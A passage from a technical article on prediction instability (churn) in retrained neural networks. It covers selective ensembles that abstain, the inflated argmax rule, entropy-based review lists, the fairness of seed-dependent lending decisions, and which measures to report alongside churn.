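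With one extra retraining, the ranking is very coarse, because two networks either agree or disagree on each molecule. On BACE they disagree on about 39 of the 242 test molecules. A 30 percent review list has room for about 73, and the ranking can't determine which molecules should fill the other 34 places. A developer could fill them with the molecules with predicted probabilities closest to 50 percent. This would probably catch more flips, but Prastalo and Jablonka did not test it.

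Molecules can also be ranked by a single network's uncertainty, which requires no extra training. Prastalo and Jablonka measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The 10 percent of molecules with the highest entropy contained 21 to 47 percent of flips, compared with 25 to 60 percent for the 10 percent with the highest churn.

They describe the churn score in this comparison as coming from one extra retraining, but it almost certainly used all ten runs. With ten runs and two classes, no molecule's flip rate can exceed 0.56, so the top tenth of BACE molecules could contain at most about 34 percent of the flips. The churn ranking caught 33.2 percent, close to that maximum, while entropy caught 26.7 percent. Across the nine datasets, entropy caught 71 to 97 percent as many flips as the churn ranking did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one extra retraining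 beats entropy, and a developer should try entropy first. Entropy won't always be enough, since Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's confidence was a poor guide to whether networks with other seeds would agree.

Having a person review an unstable prediction helps only if the reviewer has or can get information that wasn't in the network's input. A chemist can test a molecule in the laboratory, and a doctor can order another scan. A reviewer who sees only the features the network used may have to guess.

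### Letting the model abstain

A selective ensemble gives no answer when its members' votes are too evenly divided. Black and colleagues train n networks, count their votes for each class, and take the two highest counts, n_A and n_B. They then calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of these n_A + n_B votes were a fair coin toss. The ensemble returns the leading class if that probability is at most α, usually 0.05, and abstains otherwise.

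Suppose an ensemble answers only when fair coin flips would have less than a 5 percent chance of splitting at least as unevenly as its votes. If nine of ten networks would approve a loan, that chance is 2.1 percent, so the ensemble approves the loan. If eight of ten would approve it, the chance is 10.9 percent, so the ensemble abstains. With five networks, the chance is 6.25 percent even for a unanimous vote, so the ensemble can never answer.

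The table gives the votes required with two classes, and the share of test cases on which ensembles of networks with different seeds abstained.

| Networks | Votes needed | Adult (%) | Taiwanese Credit (%) | German Credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| 15 | 12 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 16.5 |

The guarantee is that, for any test example, a selective ensemble returns a class other than the mode prediction with probability at most α. The mode prediction is the class that networks from the same training procedure predict most often, and it may be wrong. If most retrained networks reject an applicant who would have repaid the loan, a larger ensemble will reject that applicant more reliably.

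Black and colleagues also prove that two selective ensembles disagree on at most a share 2(α + β) of cases, where β is an upper limit on the abstention rate. A case also counts as a disagreement if one ensemble answers and the other abstains. With 20 networks, this limit on disagreement is about 15 percent on Adult and 43 percent on German Credit.

The observed results were much better. Among 24 single networks trained on German Credit, at least two disagreed on 57 percent of test cases, while selective ensembles never made conflicting predictions on any of the seven datasets. This count evidently excludes abstentions, since ensembles of five also had no conflicts but abstained on every case. If 60 percent of networks would approve an applicant, an ensemble of ten would abstain about 95 percent of the time and approve the loan about 5 percent of the time. The seeds therefore still affect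 whether this applicant gets a loan immediately or has to wait for a review.

Abstaining gave up few useful answers. On German Credit, ordinary ensembles of 20 were right for 74.7 percent of applicants, while selective ensembles were right for 66.4 percent and abstained on 16.5 percent. The ordinary ensembles must therefore have been right on only about half of the cases where the selective ones abstained. The same calculation gives about half for Adult and Taiwanese Credit.

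The guarantee covers only the kind of variation that the developer samples, which for Black and colleagues meant changing the seed or removing one training example. Two ensembles trained on different samples might still confidently give opposite answers. This is a serious limitation for the chemistry datasets, where most churn seems to come from the training sample.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, vary the training data by drawing bootstrap samples. They measure self-consistency, the probability that two of the resulting models give a person the same prediction, which equals one minus the flip rate. Their ensemble abstains if self-consistency is below a chosen level. Ordinary bagging with a majority vote would still return a prediction after a vote of 51 to 49, even though another bag could easily reverse it. The paper also describes a version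 that takes a vote among bags of models instead of single models. Each bag's prediction is more stable than a single model's, so this version should abstain less often, but it requires training many more models.

### Returning more than one class

The inflated argmax, the rule of Soloff and colleagues that can return several classes, is useful when a short list is better than no answer. For a tolerance ε, let R_j be the set of score lists in which class j leads every other class by at least ε/√2. If p is the list of predicted probabilities, the rule returns

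every class j for which distance(p, R_j) < ε

where distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With ε = 0.05, the required lead is about 3.5 percentage points. The table applies the rule to a picture that may show a coat, a dress or a shirt.

| Coat | Dress | Shirt | Highest probability | Inflated argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | Coat | Coat or dress |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 | Dress | Coat or dress |
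| 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 | Coat | Coat |
| 0.345 | 0.335 | 0.320 | Coat | Coat, dress or shirt |

In the first row, the smallest change that would give "dress" the required lead is to raise its probability by 2.3 points and lower that of "coat" by the same amount. That change is a distance of 0.032, so the rule includes "dress". "Shirt" would need a change of about 0.20 to gain the required lead, so the rule leaves it out. If retraining moved the probabilities from the first row to the second, the usual prediction would change, but the inflated argmax would return the same two classes.

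Soloff and colleagues prove that if two lists of class probabilities are less than ε apart, the sets of classes that the inflated argmax returns for them have at least one class in common. They also prove that no other rule with this property can return a single class where the inflated argmax returns several, provided the rule treats all classes alike and always includes the most likely class.

Combined with an average over all possible resampled training sets, the rule limits the share of training examples whose removal could leave the old and new answers with no class in common. The limit is

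(1/ε²) × (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) × p/(1 − p)

where L is the number of classes, n is the number of training examples, and p is now the chance that a resampled training set contains a given example. For Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures and half of them in each sample, the limit is 0.6 percent, or about 360 pictures. For bagging on the 968 BACE molecules, it is 36 percent, which is too high to be of much use.

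As with bagging alone, using a finite number of networks weakens the guarantee much further. Edelhertz and colleagues quote a version with an additional term for the number of networks. For the 1,000 networks in the Fashion-MNIST test, that version's limit is far above 100 percent, and it would take more than 40,000 networks to bring it below that. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the perfect stability in that test, which is an experimental result.

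Edelhertz and colleagues tested the rule on interviews about deaths in four countries. They trained networks on 6,115 deaths to choose among five groups of causes, and tested them on 1,726 deaths in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. They removed 500 training examples, one at a time. Instability in the table is the share of removals that changed the answer. The strict measure (Jaccard) counts a change from "cancer" to "cancer or infection" as half a change, while the lenient one doesn't count it.

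| Method | Only the correct cause returned (%) | Correct cause included (%) | Average instability, lenient (%) | Average instability, strict (%) | Highest instability, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.1 | 58.1 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 98.6 |
| Single network, inflated argmax | 57.0 | 60.1 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 96.0 |
| Average of 500 networks | 59.0 | 59.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90.8 |
| Average of 500, inflated argmax | 57.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 49.3 |

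The inflated argmax removed almost all the instability that remained after averaging, according to the lenient measure. It made no difference on average under the strict measure, although it nearly halved the instability of the least stable case. The rule still has boundaries, so a small change in probability can add or remove a second cause.

The short lists also often omit the correct cause. The averaged networks' answers included it for only 61 percent of deaths. A family or health ministry that needs the correct cause to be on the list would do better with conformal prediction, which builds lists that include the correct class with a chosen probability.

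### Is it unfair for an outcome to depend on a seed?

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant whom half of its equally accurate models would have approved. The lender can point to the features its model used, but it has no good reason for using that model rather than another. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's doctoral thesis, calls such decisions effectively arbitrary. Such arbitrariness is most objectionable when the decision is important and the applicant believes it reflects a careful assessment.

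Arbitrariness also complicates comparisons between groups. If one model wrongly rejects more women than men, the next training run may produce a model with a smaller or reversed gap. Cooper and colleagues found that once they accounted for arbitrariness, predictions on most of the standard fairness datasets were close to fair, even without any method for improving fairness. They conclude that researchers should reconsider how they measure fairness. However, two groups can have the same error rate while many people in both receive decisions that are little better than random.

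A lender could train one model, keep it for years and apply it to everyone. Applicants with identical records would then get the same answer, which is a benefit. But some applicants would still be rejected because of the seed the lender happened to choose, and using only one model would hide this. A consistent rule can also be arbitrary for reasons unrelated to seeds, such as rejecting people because of a feature that has nothing to do with whether they repay.

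Some randomness may be better than every lender making the same error. Suppose 40 percent of retrained models would reject a person who would repay, and this person applies to three lenders. If all three use the same model, the chance of three rejections is 40 percent. If each independently trains its own, the chance falls to 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. The expected number of rejections is 1.2 in both cases, but the person is much more likely to get a loan from at least one lender when the models are separate. Averaging makes the lenders' decisions more alike and could remove this advantage.

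However, models trained on similar data share many mistakes, so three lenders' decisions won't be fully independent. Variety among models also doesn't help someone whom every model rejects, or a patient who receives one diagnosis and can't seek another.

The strongest reason not to act on unstable predictions is that they contain little information. On the credit datasets, the ordinary ensemble was right only about half the time on the cases where the selective one abstained. In such cases, the lender should gather more evidence. If it can't, and has a limited number of loans to offer, an open lottery among the borderline applicants would be more honest than letting an undisclosed seed determine who gets a loan. It would also prevent a developer from trying several seeds and keeping the one that favours a particular person.

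### A model with no churn at all

A model that always predicts the most common class has zero churn, because retraining doesn't change its predictions. A selective ensemble of such models would never abstain, since its members would always agree. In BBB-Martins, 78 percent of test molecules pass from the blood into the brain, so a model that predicts "passes" for every molecule is 78 percent accurate but finds none of the molecules that stay out of the brain. The trained network has 8.0 percent churn but is 86.7 percent accurate.

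Accuracy doesn't always show the problem. On ClinTox, a drug toxicity dataset that Prastalo and Jablonka excluded from their main comparison, a constant model that always predicts the more common class is 92.8 percent accurate, while the trained network is 91.8 percent accurate. A developer who looked only at accuracy and churn would prefer the constant model. A constant model can also be well calibrated. If it gives every BBB-Martins molecule a 78 percent chance of passing, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the test set but useless for telling molecules apart.

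ChemBERTa became such a model on BBBP when the disagreement penalty was too strong. Its churn fell from 4.7 percent to about 0.2 percent, but Prastalo and Jablonka call this improvement meaningless.

### What to report beside churn

Each of these failures would show up in a measure other than churn.

| Measure | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, beside that of always predicting the most common class | Stable predictions that are no better than a constant |
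| Calibration | Probabilities that became less reliable as the networks came to agree |
| Accuracy and churn for each class | A model that is stable because it ignores the rarer class |
| Abstention rate, overall and for each class | Consistency that comes from not answering |
| Compute for training and for each prediction | Stability that comes from running more networks |

Per-class results matter for abstention too. In the most unbalanced chemistry datasets, predictions for the rarer class change most often, so an ensemble that abstains on unstable cases will probably abstain on that class most. The overall abstention rate could be low even if the model rarely makes a prediction for the rarer class, which contains the molecules a chemist most wants to find.

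A fair comparison has to account for compute. A selective ensemble of 20 networks takes about ten times as much compute as twin-bootstrap, both for training and for each prediction. A developer with enough compute for 20 networks should compare the selective ensemble with an ordinary average of 20 networks, not with a single network.

Miller and Blume argue that when models are about equally accurate, the stability of individual predictions should be a primary criterion for choosing between them. This is sensible for the regressions and networks they compared, because all of them had learned to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. On a dataset like ClinTox, a developer should first check that both models can identify the rarer class.
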